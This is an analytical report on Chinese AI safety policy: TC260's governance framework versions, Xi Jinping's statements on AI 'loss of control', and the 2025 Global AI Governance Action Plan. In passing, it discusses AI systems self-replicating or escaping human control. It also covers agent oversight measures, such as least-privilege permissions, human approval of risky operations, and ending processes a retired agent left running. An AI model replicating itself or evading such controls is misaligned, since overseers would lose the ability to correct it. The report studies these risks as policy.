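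Chinese policy, however, favors open release. In version 1.0, TC260 recommended making AI technologies available "under open-source terms" to strengthen the supply chain, and the 2023 Initiative encourages the same. Open publication protects China if foreign suppliers cut it off, and it attracts users abroad to Chinese models. Restricting the release of the most capable models would reduce both benefits, which probably explains the thin countermeasure better than any failure to see the danger.

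### Grading risk

In 2024 TC260 proposed only to grade AI *systems* by their features, functions and uses. Version 2.0 grades *risks* by the level of intelligence, the nature of the application and its scale. SESEC lists five levels of risk: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. Regulators in each sector are to adapt the scheme to their own field. Sheehan and Singer call it "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic".

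Two imaginary cases show how it might work. The grades in the table are illustrations and do not come from TC260.

| Factor | Hospital triage tool | Widely downloaded open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Level of intelligence | Modest: it ranks patients by urgency from a fixed set of measurements | High: it writes code and answers technical questions in any field |
| Nature of the application | Grave: a mistake can delay urgent treatment | Open: whoever downloads it decides |
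| Scale | One hospital, or thousands if health authorities adopt it | Very large, and the publisher cannot count the users |
| Plausible grade | Considerable in one hospital, major nationwide | Moderate if judged by typical office use, major or extremely serious if judged by the worst plausible use |

The triage tool is fairly easy. Health officials know its purpose, can find out how many hospitals use it, and have authority over those hospitals. They might disagree over "considerable" or "major", but they would be disagreeing about facts they can check.

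The open-weight model is much harder to grade, because two of the three factors depend on what other people do with it after release. It also belongs to no sector, so it is unclear who would grade it under a scheme that relies on sector regulators. The level of intelligence is the only factor its developer can measure in advance, and it would also matter most for a limit on frontier AI. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The names of TC260's levels include no such figure, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites the Asia Society's finding that no Chinese regulation has formally set up a risk classification comparable to the EU's.

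### The framework against the four tests

The framework is more specific than the 2023 Initiative. It names an activity, training on weapons data, and a capability, self-replication.

Like the nuclear test ban, the rule about weapons data sets the permitted amount at zero, but the ban's negotiators had a much clearer idea of what they were forbidding. The other possible threshold is in the governance part of version 1.0, where TC260 proposed that the authorities register AI systems "whose computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold" and require them to have safety protection from design to maintenance. This is the closest the 2024 text comes to a rule for frontier models specifically, but it gives no number. Registration would not cap anything, though the government would learn which models exist, and it would need that information to impose any cap.

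Verification is weak. Under version 1.0, developers should test regularly, try models out in isolated environments and write detailed reports on the problems they find, but they need not send the reports to anyone. Service providers should report safety incidents to the authorities, so officials would hear about a danger after something had gone wrong. Version 2.0 calls for a safety assessment system. Sheehan and Singer highlight this proposal and add that the science of measuring such risks is immature in China and elsewhere.

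The framework is voluntary, so breaching it carries no consequences. A court could not enforce it against a company that trained on weapons data. It therefore fails the fourth test completely, and the third for every frontier risk. Any binding limit would have to come from later standards and regulations.

### The standards that followed, and version 3.0

In January 2025, four months after releasing version 1.0 of the framework, TC260 published a draft "AI Safety Standards System (V1.0)" listing the existing and future technical standards needed to implement it. By October, some of these standards, which covered labeling AI-generated content, were in force. Ten days after releasing version 2.0 of the framework, the committee invited organizations to help draft a national standard on classifying and grading AI applications.

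Sheehan and Singer compare the framework with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, which is also voluntary, and predict that China will turn its own into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster. The labeling standards partly support this prediction. But labeling concerns online content, which CAC has regulated for years, and breaches are easy to see. A standard on weapons knowledge or runaway systems would need tests that specialists are still developing, so the speed of the labeling work is weak evidence of how soon such a standard could arrive.

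Even a finished standard may not change much. A separate national standard, SAMR and SAC's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), took effect in November 2025. CSET's translators doubted that the authorities could enforce its stricter measures, given the "cutthroat competition" among Chinese developers and how quickly they release new models.

Framework 3.0 was released in September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Released"), which reprints CAC's notice, says that TC260 brought in CAC's data and technology support center, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, research institutes and companies. The new version keeps the sequence of risk classification, technical response and comprehensive governance, and updates each part.

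OhmyNews describes the main change as a new focus on robots and on AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. Both now have their own entries among the application risks. An appendix covers agents from deployment to retirement, and says operators should give each agent a unique identity and only the permissions it needs, and have a human approve high-risk operations. When an agent is retired, its operator should cancel its credentials and end any processes it has left running. The commentary compares this to managing personnel from hiring to departure. These measures are more concrete than the 2025 circuit breakers because an auditor could check each one in a company's access records. China had already issued a guidance document on agent identity, GB/Z 185-2026, so part of the appendix builds on existing technical work.

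The third version also has a five-level risk scale with detailed rules for each industry, and regulatory sandboxes, which are trial zones with entry criteria and conditions for exempting companies from liability. Such exemptions are useful only if officials expect companies to face some liability, so the sandboxes may be a sign that harder rules are coming for particular industries, while easing the burden on companies in the meantime.

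By early December 2026 TC260 had no known national standard that set a limit for weapons knowledge, loss of control or the release of open weights. The closest Chinese work to such a standard comes from outside the committee. It is version 2.0 of the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organization, published in July 2026. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cites it alongside the third version of TC260's framework. Like TC260's framework, it is voluntary. But the laboratory has close ties to the state, and its researcher Wang explained TC260's text on CAC's website in 2025, so the committee could easily draw on the laboratory's ideas.

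### Is the audience foreign or domestic?

If the framework is written mainly for foreigners, its passages on human survival are part of China's diplomacy and are weak evidence of future regulation. If it is written mainly for Chinese ministries and companies, it is more likely to reflect what officials believe and intend. Sheehan and Singer set out the evidence for both readings after version 2.0 was released.

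The framework seems partly intended for an international audience. The drafters tied version 1.0 to the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative and wanted it to build consensus among governments. TC260 released an official English translation with each version. A few passages call for international cooperation, such as sharing information about AI threats.

The framework had already led to Chinese standards, and CAC released version 2.0 at a domestic event. CAC could have waited a week and presented it at the UN General Assembly, but China used those meetings to launch a vaguer "AI+ International Cooperation Initiative", which encourages other countries to spread AI through their economies as China is doing. Sheehan and Singer conclude that the document is primarily domestic and gives the bureaucracy a roadmap for standards and other regulatory tools. They think it also lets China lead by example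 abroad, but doesn't lay the groundwork for any specific international agreement.

The contents of version 1.0 support them. Only one of its ten governance measures is about international cooperation. The guidelines tell staff in key sectors to use strong passwords and the public to keep children from becoming addicted to AI products, which is advice for a domestic audience. Geopolitechs offers a further domestic motive. CAC has been in no hurry to issue new binding rules since its measures on generative AI, and the yearly updates keep it influential in the meantime.

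Chinese officials and state media nonetheless present the framework to foreigners as a contribution to world governance. Lin described version 2.0 in English as a signal of China's commitment to multilateral cooperation, and Hong Yanqing, the cybersecurity law professor, called it "a China solution" that also follows international practice on labeling. On 15 September 2026, the day after version 3.0 came out, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun cited it when reporters asked about warnings from American AI researchers. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reports that he spoke of strengthening safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control", and that Xi was expected to visit Washington later that month. A spokesman can easily cite a text the day after its release, and Guo's doing so is not evidence of why the drafters wrote it.

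The additions to version 3.0 are better evidence that the framework is also meant for a foreign audience. OhmyNews reports that its appendix on trustworthy AI includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. Engineers cannot apply these principles, which address governments, above all those that Washington has pressed to keep out Chinese technology. In 2025 the same appendix began with human control. Sheehan and Singer's judgment, made a year before this version, still fits the agent rules, sandboxes and industry grading, which only Chinese regulators can use, but it no longer fits the whole document.

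## What Xi Jinping and the Politburo have said about AI risk

TC260 could write at length about self-replicating models partly because its framework was not binding. Xi Jinping and the Politburo usually give AI risk only a sentence or two, but officials across the country have to study those sentences and work them into their own documents. The leadership has changed its wording slowly since 2018, and its strongest language came only in 2026.

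### From "potential" to "unprecedented" risks

The Politburo held its first study session on AI on 31 October 2018. Gao Wen, a professor at Peking University, lectured, and Xi then spoke mainly about gaining the initiative in global technological competition. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of the state media account has two sentences on risk, near the end of a long paragraph about using AI in schools, hospitals and policing. Xi told officials to study and prevent "potential risks" and to keep AI "secure, reliable, and controllable". He also asked for laws and ethical principles. He used the same three adjectives in April 2025 and July 2026, but they don't indicate concern about frontier models in particular, since he had already applied them to AI four years before ChatGPT.

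In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, the Politburo discussed AI at its quarterly meeting on the economy. According to South China Morning Post's *China's leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks*, the leaders concluded that China must "pay attention to the development of AGI" and "take risk prevention into account". They did not specify which risks. AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means a system that matches people at most intellectual work. The Chinese term (通用人工智能) is looser and often covers general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, which is probably what the leaders meant at an economic meeting. Heide, in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, treats the readout as a first for such a senior body and a sign of a shift in the government's views.

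Xi was more specific a month later. On 30 May he chaired a meeting of the Party's National Security Commission. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *AI in China* (2023), the commission stressed the need to safeguard political security and improve the security governance of internet data and AI. "Political security" refers above all to the Party's hold on power. So at this stage the leadership treated AI as a matter of information and political stability.

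At its Third Plenum in July 2024, the Central Committee went beyond earlier instructions to pay attention to risk and called for an "AI safety supervision system". This item appears in the public safety part of the plenum's decision, alongside food and drug safety, biosecurity and cybersecurity. The Committee set 2029 as the deadline for all the reforms in the decision, including this one. But the item is a single clause, and a ministry could satisfy it with rules on deepfakes alone.

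The Politburo held its second study session on AI on 25 April 2025. Trivium China's *Politburo holds a second AI study session after seven years* (2025) notes that no other science and technology subject had received a second session. The 2018 session covered the state and trends of AI development, while the 2025 session was on "strengthening the development and supervision" of AI. In Xinhua's readout, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi describes AI as bringing an unprecedented opportunity and "unprecedented risks and challenges", whereas in 2018 the risks were described as only "potential".

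Xi also asked for three systems he had not mentioned in 2018: technology monitoring, early warning of risks, and emergency response. Chinese officials use similar arrangements for floods and epidemics. Applying them to AI would require people to measure what models can do, decide which measurements are alarming, and have the power to act on an alarm, but Xi did not assign any of these jobs.

The same readout uses "controllable" in two of its senses. Xi called for "autonomously controllable" chips and basic software, and three paragraphs later for AI itself to be controllable. The readout gives detailed instructions for achieving self-reliance, covering chips, computing power, data, taxes, procurement and training, but devotes one paragraph, about a tenth of the text, to controllable AI.

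At a session on internet governance in November 2025, Xi returned to the Party's control of online discussion. In its introduction to Xinhua's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025), CSET observes that he seemed to see AI as more of a help than a threat to that control. His later remarks about loss of control are therefore harder to explain as simply a fear of what chatbots might tell Chinese citizens.

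### What the 2026 summaries left out

On 30 January 2026 the Politburo studied "future industries", which include quantum technology, nuclear fusion, brain-computer interfaces and robots. The lecturer was Yu Xiaohui of CAICT, the research academy that helped found China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. Xinhua published its summary the next day. In CSIS's translation, *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), Xi asks officials to "guard against related risks" but does not elaborate.

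The full speech appeared four months later in the 1 June issue of *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal (Li, 2026, *Accelerating Forward-Looking Layout and Development of Future Industries*). The English translation of Xi (2026), *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries*, covers the first four of his five points, which are about planning, research, companies and state support. In the fifth point, on governance, which is in the full Chinese text, Xi asked officials to prepare for "technology out of control" (技术失控), breakdowns of ethics and misuse of data. He also repeated the three systems from April 2025 and warned against letting too many departments issue separate policies.

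In January, Xi spoke to the Politburo about technology going out of control, but the public knew only of "related risks" until June. He did not tie the remark about losing control to AI. The agenda covered many fields, so he could also have meant an engineered organism or a brain implant.

In March the legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026–2030. The Party had settled the plan's outline at a plenum in October 2025, and the plenum's recommendations repeated Xi's April list of laws, policies, application rules and ethical principles. The plan's promise to manage risk over the whole life of an AI system would cover training, the stage where a limit on frontier models would have to apply. But the plan is mostly about growth. NPR's *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026) mentions it only for the priority it gives to advances in science and technology, including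 AI.

Xi made ethics and security the last of six points in a speech to a national science and technology conference on 8 July 2026. He said that AI and other frontier technologies were developing and spreading ever faster, and that their "double-edged sword" effect was "becoming increasingly apparent" (translation from Tracking People's Daily, *Xi's 6-Point Agenda for China's Science & Technology Advancement*). He called for ethical standards in AI and the life sciences, better assessment and early warning of risks, and stronger protection of critical facilities.

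Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) reads this as a change of tone, from AI that "might go wrong" to AI that "is going wrong". That reading is partly justified, because Xi described AI's double-edged effect as increasingly apparent. But the double-edged sword metaphor covers benefits as well as harms, and Xi did not name any harm that AI had already done.

Hubei Daily (2026) printed the whole speech on the same page as part of Xinhua's Chinese summary. The summary omits the double-edged sword metaphor and the end of the passage, where Xi called for China to gain more "discourse power" and influence in making international rules. The English report, Xinhua's *Xi calls for advancing Chinese modernization through sci-tech innovation* (2026), mentions AI only as a frontier field for major projects, not in its lines on ethics and security.

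The line about discourse power is the best evidence in these domestic texts for the skeptical view of Chinese AI diplomacy. Xi told Chinese scientists that one aim of governing risky technology is influence over international rules. He may still think the risks are real, since a government can want both safety and influence, but the line does mean that promises about safety are also a way to gain influence.

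### The Shanghai speech of 17 July 2026

Nine days later Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, his first appearance there in person. Foreigners had previously known his longer remarks on AI only from summaries, but state media released the full text of this speech the same day in Chinese and English. *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026) is therefore the most complete public statement of his views on AI. He began with questions for humanity, the first of which was how people should get along with machines once they begin to think. He then made four "observations".

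| Observation | What Xi asked for | Compared with earlier texts |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Open source, sharing, and AI in every industry | Continues the 2023 Initiative, despite growing worry about the misuse of open models |
| Risk | Laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response; AI always under human control; no "overstretching" of national security | Recommends the domestic formula of April 2025 to all countries and adds the complaint about foreign restrictions |
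| Civilizations | AI that does not erode cultures and whose values reflect "humanity's common values" | In 2023 AI *development* had to respect these values; now people should shape the values of AI itself |
| Global governance | A "consensus-based" framework "at an early date", a role for the UN, help for poorer countries | In April 2025 he wanted global "standards, and norms" as well as frameworks |

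Risk was the second of four points, whereas it came last in both the January and 8 July speeches. Analysts have also closely examined several phrases in the observation.

The first phrase is "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险). The same two Chinese terms name categories in the 2025 framework from TC260, the standards committee, where translators render the second as "derivative". Xi was therefore probably using the committee's classification. Both categories are broad, and the derivative one includes loss of human control. The phrase shows that TC260's technical work had reached Xi, which matters for predicting later rules, but it does not show which risks worry him most.

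The phrase "always under human control" repeats the 2023 Initiative, and Xi again left control undefined.

The phrase "forestall loss of control" (防范失控) is new, and it appears in his closing paragraph rather than in the observation on risk. In the English text, AI is advancing at "a staggering speed" and people must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In the Chinese sentence, the faster AI advances, the more precisely regulators must judge how far to go and the more promptly they must improve the measures against loss of control. The English loses this link. Read strictly, the Chinese makes the strength of safeguards depend on the pace of the technology, so a government that accepted it would have to tighten its controls after every jump in capability. It would also have to avoid going too far, because judging the extent of regulation "precisely" means avoiding rules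 that are too heavy as well as too light.

Immediately after calling for human control, Xi asked countries to oppose overstretching national security and "placing one country's security over that of others". Chinese officials had used the complaint about overstretching against American trade restrictions for years, and *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) leads with it. Its position in the speech matters more than its wording, because the 2023 Initiative had put human control and the complaint about foreign restrictions in separate proposals, while the Shanghai speech put them in one paragraph.

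Xi's sentence, like the Initiative's clause on supply chains, would give a government grounds to object if others withheld chips to enforce a cap on training. He did not say how to tell an overstretched security claim from a sound one. The sentence could also embarrass Beijing. Press reports in July suggested that China might restrict foreign access to its own open-source models, and it would presumably cite national security.

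Xi's paragraph on domestic rules is the least new part of the speech. He said that China was "continuously improving" its laws, policies, application norms and ethical principles. He gave the same list at the April 2025 session, but there he told officials to "speed up" the work. He called for new monitoring and emergency response systems in his advice to all countries, not in his account of what China would do.

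*President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), the summary for foreign readers from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, keeps "always under human control" but leaves out the sentence on loss of control. It was the third official summary that year to omit Xi's strongest words on risk. This suggests that the leadership doesn't talk about loss of control mainly to impress foreigners, since its press offices would then be unlikely to cut those words from texts meant for foreigners. The evidence is limited, though, because summaries cut a great deal and, in this case, the full English speech was available the same day.

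### What did "loss of control" mean?

DigiChina's *Forum* on the conference collected the first detailed foreign analyses of the speech. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes that it contains Xi's first known mention of loss of control specifically in relation to AI. She thinks he probably meant systems that misbehave. But she is not convinced by the speech or other signals that China's leaders worry about *alignment* in the sense safety researchers use. Alignment in that sense is the problem of making an advanced system pursue its designers' intended goals even when it is capable enough to pursue others.

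Arcesati sees Xi's distinction between inherent and secondary risks as the one hint that he had flaws in the models themselves in mind. But the distinction matches TC260's categories, which makes it weaker evidence, because the committee's "inherent" list includes theft and trade disputes as well as design flaws. Xi's third observation, in which he wanted to shape the values of AI, best supports an alignment reading. But he was talking about the diversity of civilizations, and "humanity's common values" is a Party slogan for peace, development, fairness, justice, democracy and freedom. He was asking for AI that respects different cultures, which a developer could deliver without solving the alignment problem.

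Arcesati also draws on an essay that the Party's top theory journal published the day before the speech. Taken at face value, she writes, the essay points to a wider idea of human control that includes preserving human judgment, subjectivity and power. The safety researchers' idea is much narrower. If a city government followed all the advice of an AI system without checking it, and the system did exactly what its designers intended, a safety researcher would say that the system was under control, but on the essay's view the officials would have lost control.

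The two ideas also lead to different rules. A government worried about runaway systems would test models before release and might limit training, while one worried about the decline of human judgment would require a person to approve important decisions and could leave the size of models alone. Xi's closing appeal to guide AI "with human wisdom" fits the essay, but he also links control measures to the speed of the technology, which fits the safety researchers' view better. The journal has great authority, but Xi's own words are stronger evidence of what he means than an essay published there.

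Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group sees "a subtle but meaningful posture shift" in Xi's two July speeches. In the past, she writes, leaders left safety to the end of their remarks or mentioned it only out of duty. The published texts mostly support her reading, although the 8 July speech still put safety at the end. She attributes the shift to the progress of Chinese models. While they lagged, officials treated the safety of foundation models as a distant problem and thought regulating applications was enough. Now that Chinese models are near the frontier, she argues, a country that wants to lead has to address the concerns of others, including the more than 200 researchers and former heads of state who called in 2025 for binding "red lines" on AI.

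Lu leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic. The order of events in 2026 slightly favors real concern, because Xi spoke to the Politburo behind closed doors about technology out of control almost six months before he raised loss of control in front of foreign leaders. But Lu's explanation works equally well without real concern, because companies selling Chinese models abroad benefit from a government that sounds responsible. A rule that burdened a leading Chinese developer would be better evidence.

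Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China reads Xi's speech as a call for new laws, technical monitoring and emergency response. She predicts more testing of capabilities before release and stricter limits on what Chinese companies may release. Her forecast may be right, but the speech gives it little support, because Xi addressed those requests to all countries and dropped "speed up" from his domestic list. Schaefer also stresses that Xi recommitted China to open source, even though more powerful open models are more dangerous and training costs are pushing companies to close them. She thinks Beijing sees a rare chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. That would be a reason for Beijing to avoid the strict release rules she predicts.

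Chinese commentary gave the speech a different emphasis. Jiang Tianjiao, an associate professor at Fudan University, explained it in the state magazine *Beijing Review* as a case for open source code and shared technology. He named data security, cyber risk and the development gap as the problems to manage. His account gave little hint that foreign specialists were debating what the speech had to do with runaway AI systems.

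### From instructions to official acts

The table shows roughly what percentage of each published readout or speech deals with risk, by word or character count, and what followed. Nearly all the rest of each text concerns research, industry, talent and international cooperation.

| Statement | New wording on risk | Share on risk | Official act that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study session, October 2018 | "Potential risks" | 5% | Ethical principles and norms from an expert committee, 2019 and 2021 |
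| Politburo meeting, April 2023 | Risk prevention alongside general AI | One clause | Generative AI measures of July 2023, already in draft |
| Third Plenum, July 2024 | An AI safety supervision system | One clause | TC260's framework and plan for standards |
| Study session, April 2025 | "Unprecedented" risks; monitoring, warning, response | 10% | The same three systems in the State Council's "AI+" opinions and the Five-Year Plan |
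| Study session, January 2026 | Technology out of control | 5% | None known |
| Science conference, 8 July 2026 | Double-edged sword "increasingly apparent" | 8% | None known |
| Shanghai speech, 17 July 2026 | Forestalling loss of control | 11% | TC260's framework 3.0, which was due anyway |

Of the Politburo's study sessions, only the one in April 2025 can be clearly traced in later policy. Four months later, the State Council used almost exactly Xi's words in its "AI+" opinions when it told departments to set up systems for technology monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. The legislature then amended the Cybersecurity Law, with effect from January 2026, to add an article on AI that includes risk monitoring and assessment. The article gives the session's instruction a counterpart in national law, but it states what the state will do and sets no limits for developers.

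The 2023 case shows that a Politburo statement can also help loosen rules. CAC published a strict draft of its generative AI rules on 11 April, more than two weeks before the Politburo met. The leaders then stressed development and innovation as well as risk, and the final rules in July were easier on companies than the draft. This loosening was the first act to follow a Politburo statement on general AI. The meeting was probably one cause among several, since other ministries and the companies also pressed for changes.

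The influence of the July 2026 speeches is hard to judge because they are so recent and some of the work they might have influenced was already under way. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the research institute New America who attended the Shanghai conference, heard smaller sessions discuss whether humanoid robots should carry lifelong identity numbers. In September TC260 recommended a unique identity for every AI agent. Officials and engineers were already discussing the idea before Xi spoke and would probably have pursued it without him.

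None of these statements meets all four tests of a binding limit. Xi has never publicly named an activity that developers must not carry out, such as training above a certain scale. He has set no threshold and attached no consequence. For verification, he has asked for monitoring but has not said who would monitor whom.

Xi has not explicitly told officials to set a numerical threshold for AI risk. But to carry out his April 2025 instruction on early warning, they would need one for frontier models, because someone must decide which test result triggers a warning. As of early December 2026, no ministry was known to have published such a threshold.

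## The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025

In April 2025 Xi asked Chinese officials for early warning and emergency response on AI risk. Three months later his government recommended some of the same measures to other countries in the Global AI Governance Action Plan. The World AI Conference in Shanghai published the plan on 26 July 2025, the day Premier Li Qiang opened the conference. ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), a notice from the American standards body, presents the plan's 13 points as practical steps toward carrying out the 2023 Initiative.

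The plan, like the Initiative, is not binding, and it is unclear whether any other government backs it. China Daily (2025) credits China and "global partners" with initiating it jointly, but the official English text, *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025), attributes it to the conference and lists no signatories. On 30 July China's representative to the UN sent the plan to the Secretary-General, as the mission had done with the Initiative. The Spanish edition of the letter, *Carta de fecha 30 de julio de 2025 dirigida al Secretario General* (United Nations, 2025), places the plan under an agenda item on economic and social follow-up to UN conferences, which concerns development rather than security.

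### Six points on development and one on safety

The table sorts the 13 points by their main subject.

| Subject | Points | Number | Matters covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 9 | 6 | Innovation, industry, data, energy use, public services |
| Access | 4, 5, 12 | 3 | Infrastructure, open source, help for developing countries |
| Standards | 8 | 1 | Work through international standards bodies |
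| Safety | 10 | 1 | Assessment, testing, emergencies, misuse |
| Institutions | 11, 13 | 2 | The UN, and forums for companies and researchers |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Point 7 includes energy and water efficiency standards, and the data centers in point 4 could count as development. Under any classification, safety gets at most one whole point, point 10, though it is the longest of the 13 and makes up about a tenth of the text. Some points on other subjects, such as government use of AI, also contain safety clauses. The China Daily commentary is consistent with this weighting and puts "aligning AI with development goals" at the center of the plan's six principles.

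The Action Plan omits much of the 2023 Initiative, including the demand that AI always remain under human control and the clauses on terrorists and military AI. On control, it keeps only the looser word "controllability". Li Qiang told the conference that humanity should harness and control AI however the technology evolves, according to Geopolitechs (2025), and Xi restated the demand in 2026, so Beijing had not abandoned it. The Action Plan also omits the attacks on "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures", and calls only for efforts to "reduce and remove technology barriers".

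### What point 10 would need in order to bind

All six sentences of point 10 begin with "We need to", where "we" means everyone the plan addresses, from governments to individual citizens. Point 10 creates no obligations because it doesn't assign these tasks to any specific party.

Point 10 first calls for "timely risk assessment" and measures to prevent or respond to the risks. A company could meet this request by assessing its own model, on its own criteria, after release. A rule would have to specify who does the assessment, which models it covers and whether it comes before training or before release. It would also have to bar the company from going ahead after a bad result.

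The Global AI Governance Action Plan asks countries only to "explore" approaches to tiered management, which is weaker wording than in 2023, when China urged them to "carry out" tiering. A binding tiering requirement would need published tiers with a duty attached to each. If it covered several countries, they would also need to use the same tiers, because otherwise a developer could release its model from whichever country assigned it the lowest tier.

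The wording on testing and evaluation became firmer. In 2023 China wanted to "promote the establishment of" a testing system, and in 2025 it asked countries to "build" one. A working system needs a list of dangerous capabilities, an agreed way to elicit them from a model, testers with enough access to do so, and a threshold for failure, without which testing would only produce reports.

States already accept a duty to share information about nuclear accidents. After Chernobyl, they negotiated the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, to which China belongs. It requires a government to notify other countries at once of an accident whose radioactive release could seriously affect them, and specifies the details to supply. A similar duty for AI would need a definition of a reportable event, a deadline and a recipient. It would be among the easier parts of point 10 to accept,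 because a government could report incidents without restricting any model.

Emergency response would require each government to name an office that others can reach at any hour and to give it the legal power to make a developer suspend a model. China was still setting up these arrangements at home when the plan came out.

Interpretability means being able to explain why a model produced a given output. Researchers have no agreed measure of it for large models, so a rule could not sensibly require a certain degree of it. A rule could instead require developers to spend a fixed share of their research budget on interpretability. It could also require them to publish their test results, which would count toward the "transparency" that the Global AI Governance Action Plan mentions in the same sentence as interpretability.

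The Action Plan proposes to "explore" ways of tracing AI services to prevent misuse. A binding version would put an identifier on each service, require the provider to keep logs for a set period, and specify which authorities may read them. Like TC260's measure on tracing end use, it could not trace an open-weight model once users had downloaded it.

On 25 July, in the same week, Andrew Yao and other scientists released the *Shanghai Consensus*, which is more specific than the Action Plan. It came out of an AI safety dialogue in Shanghai that two founding members of CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes, helped to host. According to Geopolitechs, it calls on developers to obtain third-party assessments before deployment and to inform the authorities if a model reaches a critical capability, such as helping non-experts make biochemical weapons. It also calls on countries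 to agree on verifiable red lines and to create a technically capable body to coordinate them. Officials had probably finished the Action Plan by then, so they did not reject this particular statement. But the same series of dialogues had proposed red lines in Beijing in March 2024, so the drafters had 16 months to consider the idea.

The Action Plan specifies no capability threshold, does not call for a halt to development, and gives no body enforcement powers.

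### Open source, the UN and shared safety assessments

In point 5, the Action Plan calls for cross-border open-source communities and platforms, and for open sharing of technical documentation. It also calls on countries to develop an open-source compliance system and to "clarify and implement" technical safety guidelines for open-source communities. "Implement" is a stronger verb than most of those in point 10, but the guidelines do not exist yet and the plan does not outline them. The plan also does not connect the two points, so a developer whose model did badly in the risk testing described in point 10 could still publish its parameters under point 5.

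The last sentence of point 5 supports the open flow of "non-sensitive" technology resources, which implies that a government may hold back sensitive ones. The plan leaves each government to decide which resources are sensitive. Beijing could therefore restrict foreign access to its best open-weight models, as press reports in July 2026 suggested it might, without contradicting the plan, and Washington could defend its chip controls on the same grounds.

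Point 11 calls on countries to honor the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital policy that the UN General Assembly adopted in September 2024, and to "take the U.N. as the main channel". In the General Assembly each state has one vote and developing countries are the majority, whereas the G7 and the American-led network of safety institutes were small groups that Western governments had started. The plan supports creating two UN bodies, a scientific panel and a dialogue among governments, neither of which would write rules. It also calls for respecting "developmental differences", which would allow a poorer country to apply lighter rules. Point 11 does not call for a treaty on frontier AI, though it does not rule one out. The plan also does not mention the separate world organization that Li Qiang proposed on the same day.

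Point 12, on building capacity in developing countries, contains the plan's most technical offer. It lists "building mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment" among the things that leading AI countries could do. Under mutual recognition, one country accepts another's test results, so a company need not repeat the tests. Geopolitechs translates the phrase as mutual recognition of testing *platforms*, which would mean accepting each other's laboratories. Under either translation, the participants would have to agree on what to test and what counts as passing, so the proposal implies more common rules than all of point 10.

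The Common Criteria arrangement for information technology shows how mutual recognition could work. About 30 countries accept each other's certificates for the security of products such as smart cards, up to a limited level of scrutiny. Some of these countries issue certificates, and others only accept them. For AI, most developing countries would only accept certificates, because they have no laboratories that can test a frontier model. Recognition would then be one-way, and a Chinese certificate would help a Chinese model enter their markets. The United States and Britain have their own evaluators, so mutual recognition with China would require each side to trust the other's testers. The plan, however, lists mutual recognition as a way to support developing countries.

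For frontier AI, the plan fails all four tests of a binding limit. Point 9 comes closest to a rule, stating that public bodies should regularly assess the safety of the AI they use in health care, education and transport. This names an activity and a kind of check. A state could make it binding by setting an interval, a pass mark and a duty to switch off any system that fails. Such a rule would cover hospitals and schools but not the laboratory that trained the model.

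### What China proposed next

On 23 September 2025, China presented another proposal during the UN meetings in New York. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *AI+ International Cooperation Initiative* (2025) begins with AI's power to transform economies and its value for the UN's development goals. People's Daily Online's *How China's 'AI+' initiative is powering shared global growth* lists its five priorities: public well-being, technological advancement, industrial application, cultural prosperity and talent cultivation. The newspaper's example is farm drones in Mozambique, where rice output rose from about 150 to more than 400 kilograms per *mu* (a fifteenth of a hectare). Safety is not one of the five priorities, so the initiative adds nothing to point 10.

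Three more texts came out at the Shanghai conference on 17 July 2026, each from a different part of the government, despite Xi's January warning about departments issuing separate policies. NDRC, the planning commission, issued an AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan with other departments. CAC proposed an initiative on AI agents. The third text, a plan on AI ethics, was written under the guidance of MIIT, the industry ministry. CADE's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) describes it as a call for cooperation on ethics, risk management and training.

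Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026) lists the eight actions in NDRC's plan, the seventh of which is on safety governance. The Chinese text, which the financial news outlet Yicai printed in full, has less on safety than the 2025 plan. It drops risk assessment, tiered management, testing, traceability and the offer to recognize safety assessments. It narrows the sharing of information about AI risks to *cybersecurity* threat information (网络安全威胁信息), which is its only gain in precision. It aims to "study" improving interpretability, where the 2025 plan aimed to improve it.

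On open source, however, the NDRC went further than the 2025 plan, which referred to "basic resources". The NDRC proposes sharing general-purpose large models and supports countries that adapt open models to local needs. Countries have yet to jointly write the open-source safety guidelines that the Action Plan called for a year earlier.

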